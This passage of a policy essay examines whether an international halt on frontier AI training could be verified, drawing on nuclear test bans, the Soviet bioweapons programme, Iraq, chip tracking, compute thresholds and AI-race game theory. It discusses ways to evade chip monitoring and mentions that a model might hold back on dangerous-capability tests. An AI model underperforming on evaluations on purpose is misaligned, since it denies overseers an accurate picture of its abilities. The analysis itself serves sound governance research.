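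The author was therefore wrong about regulation and right about influence. American pressure, security guarantees and inspections changed enough individual decisions to stop most of the spread that the author had called unstoppable. These measures worked mainly by persuading countries not to build the weapon at all. Someone who argues today that AI can't be stopped and should be shaped could cite this as a success for shaping, but it is much closer to a halt than to safety tests.

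Other officials had been more hopeful. After China's nuclear test, President Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, what to do about the spread of nuclear weapons. In the State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*, the members concluded that a major American effort had "promise of success in halting or retarding" the spread, and they were right. They were too pessimistic, however, in doubting that other countries would abstain from building the weapons indefinitely while the superpowers kept racing. Most countries did abstain, even though the race continued for another two decades.

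The Gilpatric committee did better than the 1975 study, perhaps because its members had to consider what a determined government could do, while the CIA author extrapolated from the supply of technology. Pelopidas (2011) argues in *Oracles of proliferation* that American experts and policy makers shared a view of nuclear history that narrowed the policies they considered. They thought about carrying out existing policies faster or more intensely, and seldom about new ones.

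### How fast the rival was moving

Analysts also misjudged the Soviet Union's own progress, erring in both directions. In 1946 American intelligence expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Spies in the American project had helped the Soviet Union build its bomb sooner.

After being surprised once, the agencies mostly overestimated Soviet forces. In 1957 they predicted that the Soviets would have up to 500 long-range missiles by mid-1961, but the Soviets had four. Yusuf reports that between 1974 and 1986 analysts expected at least 10 of 17 new Soviet systems to enter service earlier than they did. He thinks the inflated estimates encouraged arms control but also gave the American security establishment a reason to build far more weapons than deterrence required.

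Agencies could also misjudge a lead in AI. A government may then refuse a slowdown that would have been safe because it overestimates its rival, or accept one and lose its lead because it underestimates its rival.

### Small explosions and earthquakes

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The main technical question was whether a country could test in secret. Explosions in the atmosphere release radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away, but an underground explosion mostly shakes the ground, as an earthquake does.

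In a March 1962 news conference transcribed by HistoryCentral, Kennedy said that instruments could detect an underground explosion, but only an on-site inspection could distinguish it from an earthquake. He said the Soviet Union might have three or four hundred earthquakes a year. By February 1963 his advisers were working with a figure of about 60 suspicious events a year, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963). McNamara thought six inspections a year, or eight to ten, would be enough to rule out a significant test with fairly high probability.

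The Soviet government had by then accepted inspections in principle. The United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three. To see how much this difference mattered, suppose there are 60 suspicious events in a year, some of them secret tests, and inspectors choose which to visit at random.

| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting the site if there is one secret test | Chance of visiting at least one site if there are six |
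|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 28% |
| 7 | 12% | 54% |
| 10 | 17% | 68% |

Real inspectors would do better than this, because other intelligence would point them to the most suspicious events. Even so, none of these numbers makes a single small test likely to be found. Seven inspections would give about an even chance of catching a country that planned a series of tests. Whether that would deter the country depends on how much it fears exposure and how much it could gain from the tests, which seismologists can't determine.

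The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, wanted much more certainty. In the State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, they warned that the Soviets could make significant advances under the draft treaty through tests too small to detect, and thought it apparent that the Soviets would never accept adequate inspection. They also argued that the United States could keep its superiority in nuclear weapons only through energetic testing in every environment, which gave them a reason to oppose the ban even if it could be checked. McCone (1963), in *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone to Secretary of Defense*, also raised the possibility of secret testing and added that a ban would preserve the Soviet lead in very large bombs.

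In August 1963 the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which were roughly the tests they could detect, and left underground tests alone. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but only weakly restrained weapons development. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out hundreds more tests underground, while France and China, which didn't sign, kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The CIA's analysts had foreseen most of this in June. They wrote that a ban limited to the atmosphere would make a weapons programme harder and more expensive for those who signed, and that underground testing would remain one road to the bomb, "albeit a bumpy one".

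The doubts about detecting small tests were well founded in 1963, but officials later relied too heavily on uncertain measurements. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Part of the problem was that seismic waves travel more efficiently through the rock under the main Soviet test site than under Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same size. In *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

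### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It is closer to a halt than any other agreement discussed here, but it has no inspections, and American officials knew they couldn't verify it. President Nixon had already given up the American programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for such weapons. For the same reason, they thought a Soviet violation would do the United States little harm.

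The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official sponsors. Around 1974 its leaders set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business and greatly expanded the secret weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It produced smallpox, plague and anthrax for use in war, and genetically engineered diseases to make them harder to treat. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas tell its history in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

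Western agencies suspected a violation long before they understood its scale. During the 1970s American analysts noticed suspicious buildings in satellite photographs. In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. American agencies blamed a leak from a military laboratory, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the US government, found the meat explanation plausible for years. He was finally able to investigate in the city in 1992, and his team confirmed the agencies' explanation by showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

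Western intelligence agencies learned how big the Soviet biological weapons programme was only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and explained what the programme's buildings were for. Satellites had been little help because tanks for growing anthrax are kept indoors and look much like tanks for making vaccines.

The American government had also damaged its credibility. In 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal poisons in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other scientists found that samples of the supposed poison, known as "yellow rain", consisted largely of bee droppings. The accusation has never been proved, and doubts about it gave people more reason to doubt the true accusation about Sverdlovsk.

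The convention still achieved something, since the United States and Britain kept to it and most countries have never built biological weapons. But the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most to American security, violated it on a vast scale for about two decades and suffered no penalty.

### Iraq, before 1991 and in 2002

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites it declared. Western agencies knew that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb but underestimated how close he was to building one. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large nuclear programme at sites Iraq had never declared. Iraqi engineers had been enriching uranium with giant electromagnets, a Manhattan Project method that analysts had assumed was too outdated for anyone to use.

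Eleven years later the American agencies made the opposite mistake. They judged in an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. They had high confidence that its weapons programmes were continuing. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme.

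After the 2003 invasion, an American-led team searched Iraq and found that it had destroyed its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. Analysts had started from the belief that Saddam was hiding something and interpreted thin evidence to fit that belief. Much of the case for mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi informant in Germany, known as Curveball, who had made up his account.

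The two mistakes are connected. Lord Butler, who led the British inquiry of 2004, found that assessments tended to overreact to previous errors. Analysts who had missed a real programme in 1990 were determined not to miss another. Sanctions and inspections had disarmed Iraq, but Saddam obstructed the inspectors just as someone hiding weapons would, so nobody in the West could easily tell whether he had disarmed or was cheating successfully.

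### A pause that biologists arranged themselves

In one well-known case, scientists restrained a technology without help from intelligence agencies. By 1974 researchers had learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. That July, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have put genes from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria.

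The pause was to last until researchers had assessed the hazards, and as far as anyone knows, nobody broke it. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US government issued binding rules for the researchers it funded.

The pause had unusual advantages. Only a small number of laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public grants, and the scientists knew one another. They expected to wait only months, and no company yet had a product to sell. But the pause bound only people who worked in the open. Soviet biologists attended the Asilomar meeting while their government was building up Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons program. A Western agency assessing the pause in 1975 might have correctly reported that every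 known laboratory was complying, yet missed the Soviet program, which was the most dangerous.

### Two kinds of mistake

Analysts and officials called restraint hopeless, or said it had failed, when it was partly working, as with the spread of nuclear weapons in 1957 and 1975, Soviet compliance with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests in the 1980s, and Iraq in 2002. They also believed restraint was working, or detected too little of the cheating, when a government was breaking its promises, as with the Soviet Biopreparat program and Iraq before 1991.

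Forecasts of nuclear spread went wrong mostly when people inferred what countries would do from what they could do. Agencies can easily make this mistake because they can photograph a reactor but can't observe a government's decision in the same way. When countries were wrongly trusted, it was mainly because they worked in secret at undeclared facilities or ones that looked civilian. Better forecasts of intentions would help agencies predict a technology's spread, but detecting hidden work requires inspections, defectors or some other way to learn what happens inside the facilities.

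The two errors also had different consequences. Excessive suspicion contributed to the Iraq war and may have lost opportunities for wider agreements, though nobody can count them. Excessive trust left Western countries without a proper defence against weapons they didn't know about. Before 1991 agencies leaned towards trust, even though the fear of being deceived by a country that cheats should make them lean towards suspicion.

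A handful of famous cases isn't enough to estimate an error rate, partly because people remember failures better than successes. There is some evidence that expertise helps. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) describes a test of 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, though not at predicting changes to national borders. A minister should therefore take an agency's forecast about a rival seriously, but ask whether the analysts studied the rival's choices or only its capabilities.

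### How much carries over to AI

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, which they didn't have and in many cases didn't much want. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons and go on improving them. The AI equivalent would be to stop new countries from reaching the frontier while the United States and China carry on. A halt would require the leaders to stop too, so the test bans and the Biological Weapons Convention are better comparisons, though less encouraging ones.

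Financial incentives make AI harder to restrain than nuclear weapons. In 1963 the CIA estimated that a minimal nuclear programme would cost $140–180 million up to the first explosion and $20–30 million a year after that. A government could save all of that money by not starting a programme. AI companies expect large profits and governments expect economic growth, so they have much less of the reluctance that kept Canada, Italy and Japan from building nuclear weapons.

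It isn't obvious whether private development makes restraint harder. Companies compete for customers and lobby against rules, which the biologists of 1974 didn't do. But a government can inspect a company on its own territory, demand its records and protect employees who report violations, and no Western government could do any of this to Biopreparat. Restraining a company is harder when its government wants it to cheat.

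AI also changes much faster. The 1963 analysts expected every country on their list except China to take between one and six years from deciding to build a device to testing it, so an agency that noticed the decision late still had time to warn ministers. If an AI developer could exceed an agreed limit within a few months, an agency that took fifteen years, or even one year, to assess a secret programme would warn them too late.

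Software is much easier to copy than a bomb. After Soviet spies stole American designs, the Soviet Union still needed reactors, plutonium and years of work to build a weapon. Someone who steals a trained AI model needs only enough chips to run it. The 1963 analysts treated the transfer of a complete weapon as a special case, but for AI the equivalent would be one of the first things to worry about. Easy copying weakens any limit on who may have existing systems, but it has less effect on a limit on building more capable ones, because someone must build a model before others can copy it.

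The best reason to think AI might be easier to control is that training a frontier model takes very large numbers of advanced chips, which come from few suppliers. A data centre full of chips is harder to hide than a tank for growing anthrax, but both kinds of equipment also have ordinary uses, so monitors would need some way to tell what a data centre was being used for.

The comparison of chips with uranium also shows how such control can fade. By 1963 CIA analysts were describing uranium, once scarce and tightly controlled, as much easier to get. Nuclear weapons still spread slowly, because most countries chose not to build them and others pressed those that wavered to stop. If China and others succeed in making advanced chips at home, restraint in AI will also depend on what governments choose, and they have more reason to want AI than most ever had to want nuclear weapons.

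## Whether a halt or slowdown could be verified

Analysts' judgements of whether a halt is feasible depend heavily on verification, the checks that show whether each side is keeping the agreement. A government that expects to catch cheating in time to respond can sign an agreement even with a country it distrusts. But it probably shouldn't sign if it might not learn of cheating for fifteen years, as with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

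In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey ways to check compliance. They consider a case where the United States and China police an agreement between them and either side is willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. They conclude that governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even soon, but only with strong political will and some cooperation from the countries under inspection. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt and therefore has a reason to find verification workable, but they are open about the weaknesses.

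### What an agency would have to watch

An AI developer needs chips, a building to hold them, electricity, and skilled researchers. Chips leave sales and customs records. Satellites can photograph a data centre under construction, but the pictures are unlikely to show whether it will hold AI chips or ordinary servers. Electricity use gives a rough idea of the data centre's size. Agencies can also notice when leading researchers change jobs or stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb.

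Agencies can collect much of this without a foreign country's permission, using satellites, signals interception and other tools that arms control treaties call national technical means. These tools reveal much less about a training run. Training a model and answering customers' questions both consist of basic arithmetic, so an agency would usually need an inspector or a trusted device inside the building to tell them apart.

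### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

The simplest method is for each country to declare its chips. Foreign inspectors would then count them, check their serial numbers, and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. Governments already have the technology for this, but they would have to let the inspectors into some of their most valuable buildings.

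Chips could also report their own location. Servers in known places would send a chip a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply would show that the chip was nearby. The chip would sign its reply with a secret digital key. A state that extracted the key could put it in another device, which would keep answering while the real chip was elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure enough to prevent this.

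Chips that have already been sold are a bigger problem. Millions exist, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of who has them. Smugglers can hide them easily because they look like other computer equipment from a distance. American export controls discourage disclosure, because a Chinese company that declared smuggled chips would be admitting that it had them. Negotiators would probably have to offer an amnesty.

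*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the institute's draft treaty, points out that the danger depends on the number of missing chips rather than their share of the total. If inspectors accounted for 99% of five million chips, the other 50,000 would still be enough for a very large secret project.

New chips are easier to track. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Taiwan's disputed status needn't prevent inspections, because Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspectors without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But China is building its own chip industry, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

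### How small a data centre can hide

If a data centre with 200,000 chips draws about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts a chip, one with 10,000 chips would draw only about 15 megawatts and be far harder to pick out. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide could already draw more than 10 megawatts.

The table shows how the problem changes with the number of chips. It uses Scher and colleagues' calculation that 16 H100s, Nvidia chips released in 2022, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit they propose for a single training run. I have assumed that larger groups of chips work together perfectly, which real ones don't.

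| Chips | Power at 1.5 kW each | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Scher and colleagues' view of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | About 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | About 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | About 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 150 kW | About 4 months | May be quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 24 kW | 2 years | Allowed without monitoring |

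Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic about detecting medium-sized sites. They think a state could probably hide a site with 5,000 chips, and might link 20 such sites to train one model. Even if this made the training 30% more expensive, a determined government could easily afford it. More places also become suitable for hiding chips over time, because chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. After three years, a secret project would need only about a quarter of the electricity for the same amount of computing.

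### Checking what the chips are doing

Switching off chips is the easiest measure to verify, because inspectors only have to check the power supply. A shutdown could suit a short pause, but it would cut off everyone who relies on existing AI services. A longer halt would need a way to let people use finished models while stopping anyone from training new ones.

One method is to limit how fast chips can communicate, which would restrict training but still let people use finished models. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model. A finished model can run on a few dozen or a few hundred chips, and the text going in and out uses very little bandwidth. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones between groups, without having to see any code. However, the slow connections could also block some harmless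 uses, such as working with video, and researchers may find ways to train models with less communication.

Inspectors could also measure how much power the chips draw, because training might use 40% of a chip's capacity and running a model 20%. A cheat could disguise training by slowing it to 20% of capacity. The run would then take twice as long, but a government might accept that. To make disguise harder, inspectors could be given full access to the code of an approved job and record its pattern of power use as it runs. After that, they would only need to check that the pattern stayed the same.

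For a more thorough check, the operator would keep a detailed log of each training run, and inspectors would repeat short parts of the run to see whether they got the same result. They would need a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak secrets. Both would also have to believe that nobody had planted a flaw in the equipment, even though American and Taiwanese companies make much of it.

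Engineers could eventually seal each chip in a box with a second processor that monitors or restricts what the chip does. If anyone tampered with the box, it would destroy the chip. Scher and Thiergart think this approach is especially promising because inspectors could change the rules remotely as AI changed.

With any of these methods, inspectors would add up the computing they had verified and see whether enough was left over for a secret training run. The totals can be misleading because chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a legitimate job of 10²⁵ operations might take 1.5 × 10²⁵. A cheat could claim to have repeated calculations and use the extra 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the limit in the draft treaty, for something else.

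A slowdown could be harder to verify than a halt if it depended on safety tests, as Amodei proposes. Inspectors would have to confirm that a company had tested the same model it was using. Secure chips could help by calculating a digital fingerprint of the model during testing and again during use. But a company could make its model do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and a model might even hold back without being made to. Scher and Thiergart say that evaluators can't yet reliably bring out everything a model can do. The number of operations is a cruder measure of danger, but inspectors can check it more easily.

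| Check | Access needed | Main way round it | Time to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring and counting chips | Foreign inspectors in data centres | Leaving chips off the register | Under 1 year |
| Chips that report their location | Secure hardware, but no visits | Extracting the secret key | 2–4 years |
| Satellite images | None | Small or ordinary-looking sites | Under 1 year |
| Switching chips off | Power readings | Hidden generators | Under 1 year |
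| Slow connections between groups | Visits and cameras, but no code | Training with less communication | Under 1 year |
| Patterns of power use | Temporary access to code | Imitating an approved job | Under 2 years |
| Repeating logged work | Full training records | Using chips that inspectors don't know about | 1–5 years |
| Sealed monitoring processors | Brief physical access to each chip | A secret flaw in the processor or box | 2–5 years |
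| Matching tested and working models | Secure hardware | Underperforming on tests | 1–4 years |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Contact with staff | Intimidation or a very small team | Under 1 year |

The times in the table are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from 2024. They thought that if a national government made the work a priority, it could have minimal versions of many checks in months and more robust ones in a few years. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on building monitoring into chips, so most of those years may still lie ahead.

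Governments that needed an agreement sooner could make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access, for example by letting them read the code. The checks that are ready now are often the ones governments would find hardest to accept. An official who calls verification impossible may therefore mean only that his government wouldn't allow these checks.

### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which their proposed treaty defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. People could keep using existing models, but developers would face strict limits on new ones.

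| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Further training of models that existed before the treaty | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together (about $500,000 in 2025) | Only in declared, monitored sites |

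Sanders and Casar's bill would pause work that used at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the treaty's limit. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would ban anyone from training another model on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous and developers keep finding ways to achieve more with the same number of operations. The treaty would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

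The United States and China would run the treaty together and could later share control with other countries. Each member would have 120 days to declare its larger groups of chips and move them to sites that inspectors could monitor. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each medium-sized training run in person. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips at a site were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

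Treaty members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, which gives those countries a reason to join. If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then take stronger measures to disrupt its project. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly propose that states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects.

The treaty would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues leave the exact test open. They suggest that safety researchers should first have years of success in solving problems and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and could require solutions to problems such as unemployment. I would call this a halt rather than a pause because the conditions are so demanding and vague.

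Because the limit is low, inspectors could miss the first violation and still prevent a disaster. Someone secretly using 1,000 chips could exceed the limit in about 12 days, perhaps before anyone noticed, but the resulting model would probably be no better than existing ones. With the same methods, a training run a hundred times larger would take those chips more than three years, and the violator would have to avoid detection for all that time.

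Scher and colleagues admit that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They suggest starting with transparency and measures to build trust, and adding stricter rules as political support grows.

### Detecting forbidden research

If governments limited only compute, researchers could still find better ways to use it. The treaty would therefore also ban research that made general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It would restrict work on better AI chips and on training models across scattered sites, because both would make cheating easier. Researchers could keep developing AI for specific purposes such as drug discovery.

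*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could enforce such a ban. It cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight of these chips would draw about 12 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home car charger. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small.

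Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, however, so someone trying to improve frontier models would need more chips and would be easier to notice. Inspectors could also examine training runs on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory might still discover something, but it would have trouble using the discovery in the world's largest data centres.

Scher lists 28 possible measures, and he thinks whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering would work best against secret projects. Governments could offer informants money and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. Known AI companies would be easier to monitor. Inspectors could work in their offices, and software could scan their code and report only suspected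 violations, which would help protect trade secrets.

Most researchers would probably obey the law. Scher guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, although he calls this speculative. Even 1% could be very dangerous if it were one well-funded government project rather than hundreds of scattered hobbyists.

Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI, few enough for agencies to keep track of the most important ones. Tracking them will help less as AI systems take over the research, because a secret project would then need chips but hardly any staff, leaving few people to recruit as informants. This is partly why Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. If Amodei is right that AI already helps to build its successors, governments may not have long before AI takes over the research.

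### What an alarm would mean

No system of checks would be perfect, so governments would have to decide what to do when one raised an alarm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is cheating, and that the checks catch 90% of cheats but raise a false alarm about 5% of honest countries.

Out of 1,000 such cases, the rival would be cheating in 100, and the checks would catch 90 of them. The checks would also raise 45 false alarms in the 900 honest cases. Of these 135 alarms, 90 would be real, so an alarm would raise the estimated chance of cheating from 10% to about 67%. Without an alarm, the estimate would fall to about 1%, because only 10 of the remaining 865 cases involve cheating.

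When there is a one in three chance that the rival is innocent, a government should ask for an inspection before it imposes sanctions or sabotages a data centre. If a second, independent check was just as accurate and also raised an alarm, the chance of cheating would rise to about 97%. The checks have to be independent because two agencies that rely on the same informant provide only one piece of evidence, as the Iraq case showed.

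These results depend heavily on how much cheating the checks catch. If a rival split its chips among small sites and the checks caught only 30% of such projects, a report that inspectors had found nothing would lower the estimated chance of cheating only from 10% to about 8%. Ministers might find such a report more reassuring than that small drop justifies.

More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If each monthly check had a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest country, that country would face at least one false accusation in nearly half of all years. An agency that feared missing a cheat might make its checks more sensitive, which would cause even more false alarms. A treaty would need a calm way to resolve accusations, or it might collapse even if every country was complying.

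### Better methods and released models

The most serious technical objection is that developers need less compute every year to reach a given level of ability. According to one estimate, the number of operations required falls by about two-thirds each year. After three years at this rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes 2.7 × 10²⁵. A limit that seemed safe when governments signed the treaty could become dangerous, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips.

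Scher and colleagues would respond by restricting research and lowering the limits when necessary. If the restrictions cut the rate of progress to a tenth, progress that now takes three years would take thirty. But progress isn't always steady. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Another such discovery could ruin a treaty with little warning. This risk is a much stronger objection to a halt lasting decades than to a pause of a year or two.

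Open-weight models cause a different problem. Scher and colleagues accept that people would keep using those already released, and would limit only further training. This makes sense if the released models are fairly harmless. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing AI wasn't obviously capable enough to speed up progress towards superintelligence much by doing research, but that assessment is less reassuring now.

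If someone released a model that could do advanced AI research, inspectors would have to monitor how people used it as well as how they trained new models. Scher and Thiergart think monitoring its use would probably be infeasible if the model ran on ordinary home computers. Governments would therefore need an agreement before anyone released such a model. Even if a halt is feasible today, it may not be in two years.

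### Inspectors as spies

Governments have good reason to worry that inspectors would steal secrets. An inspector who can read a company's code could learn methods worth billions of dollars, and some data centres also do military work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty could leak sensitive information.

Inspectors would be forbidden to take data away, and special arrangements would be allowed for sensitive sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping AI chips out of military bases so that inspectors have no reason to enter. Inspectors who must see code could live on site for a time with little contact with home. Governments could also choose checks that reveal less, such as requiring slower connections between groups of chips.

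Scher and Thiergart add that when AI is advancing quickly, stolen secrets may be out of date within months or a couple of years. This is a reasonable point about a slowdown, but it doesn't help much with a halt, because secrets would stay valuable for longer if progress stopped. But nobody could legally use a stolen training method on a large scale during a halt, so the thief would benefit mainly if the treaty collapsed.

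Scher warns that governments might also abuse the checks at home, using them to spy on political opponents or suppress legitimate research. Interviewing researchers and monitoring their computers could do a lot of harm in a country without independent courts. Protecting whistleblowers carries much less risk. The treaty's supporters reply that superintelligence could give a handful of people far more power than any inspector would have. That may be true, but the risk of abuse is still a good reason to limit what inspectors can do.

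### What only intelligence agencies could settle

Engineers can answer many of the remaining questions in public. They can find out whether slower connections prevent training, try to break sealed chips, and measure how quickly AI methods improve. Governments could pay for this research now without deciding whether they want a halt.

Other questions depend on secret information. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret government AI sites probably didn't exist, but an intelligence agency might know of one. It might also know how many chips smugglers have brought into China, whether a foreign service has learned to extract the chips' secret keys, and what Chinese officials say privately about cheating. An agency would be the best judge of how much a rival could learn from inspections.

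An agency should also know how small a data centre it can find, although it has good reason to keep this secret. If it announced that it could detect data centres with 5,000 chips but not those with 2,000, cheats would build the smaller ones.

The agency may not know its own limits very well either. It could test them by asking an ally to hide chips in groups of different sizes, and then trying to find them without help. If it found nine of ten sites with 5,000 chips but only two of ten with 1,000, ministers would have a much better idea of what an agreement could achieve, and some real evidence to use in place of my invented 90%.

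## What models of rivalry say about lead time and delay

Detecting violations matters only if both governments have some reason to want an agreement. People who say that rivals will never stop usually assume a simple game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In another, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. Which game fits the United States and China depends largely on how dangerous each government believes AI to be.

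### Two games

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive both games from one model. Two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work that matters to economies and armed forces. Each country either keeps a careful baseline pace or races by spending less effort on safety. The first to succeed wins a larger prize, and racing improves a country's chance of being first. If either country races, both receive an extra penalty, representing dangers such as losing control of the AI.

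Suppose, with invented numbers, that the country that finishes first gains 10 and the other gains 2. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of finishing first and an expected gain of 6. A country that races alone has a 75% chance of finishing first and an expected gain of 8, minus the loss from the danger. In the table, that loss is 1, and the American payoff comes first in each cell.

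| Danger costs 1 | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| US races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

The United States does better by racing if China holds back (a payoff of 7 rather than 6), and also if China races (5 rather than 3). China is in the same position. Both therefore race and get 5, although each would have got 6 if both had held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

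Now raise the cost of the danger to 4 and change nothing else.

| Danger costs 4 | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing is still the best response to a rival that races, but no longer to one that holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. Neither country has a reason to race if both expect restraint, but both will race if each expects the other to.

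With these numbers, the game becomes a stag hunt when the cost exceeds 2, a country's gain from racing alone. Each government then also has to judge how likely the other is to hold back. At a cost of 4, restraint is the better choice if that chance is above 50%. At a cost of 10, the chance only has to be above 20%, so a president could be right to try restraint even if American analysts called Chinese restraint "unlikely".

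Agencies therefore have to assess both how dangerous AI is and how dangerous the rival thinks it is. If the United States rates the danger at 4 and China rates it at 1, China will race whatever the United States does, and the best American response is to race too. A warning that convinces only one government may not change what either one does. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks, and stress that each must also know that the other sees them.

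The size of the prize and the danger may also be linked. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give one state a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when people would be most likely to lose control of it. If so, an official who expects the winner to take everything should also expect a high risk of losing control. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country can't treat its rival's choice as fixed.

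Some officials may not think they face a dilemma, because they would rather have both countries race than have both hold back. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which the payoffs for a single round fit this preference. Two unsafe developers earn 2 each, and two safe ones earn 1 each. But the risk from unsafe development builds up over the rounds. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%, both would do better by being safe.

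### Repeated choices

Governments can also change course, which lets them punish cheating. Abraham and colleagues consider two countries that choose in each round whether to race or hold back, until someone develops AGI. Both hold back at first, but if one ever races, the other races from then on.

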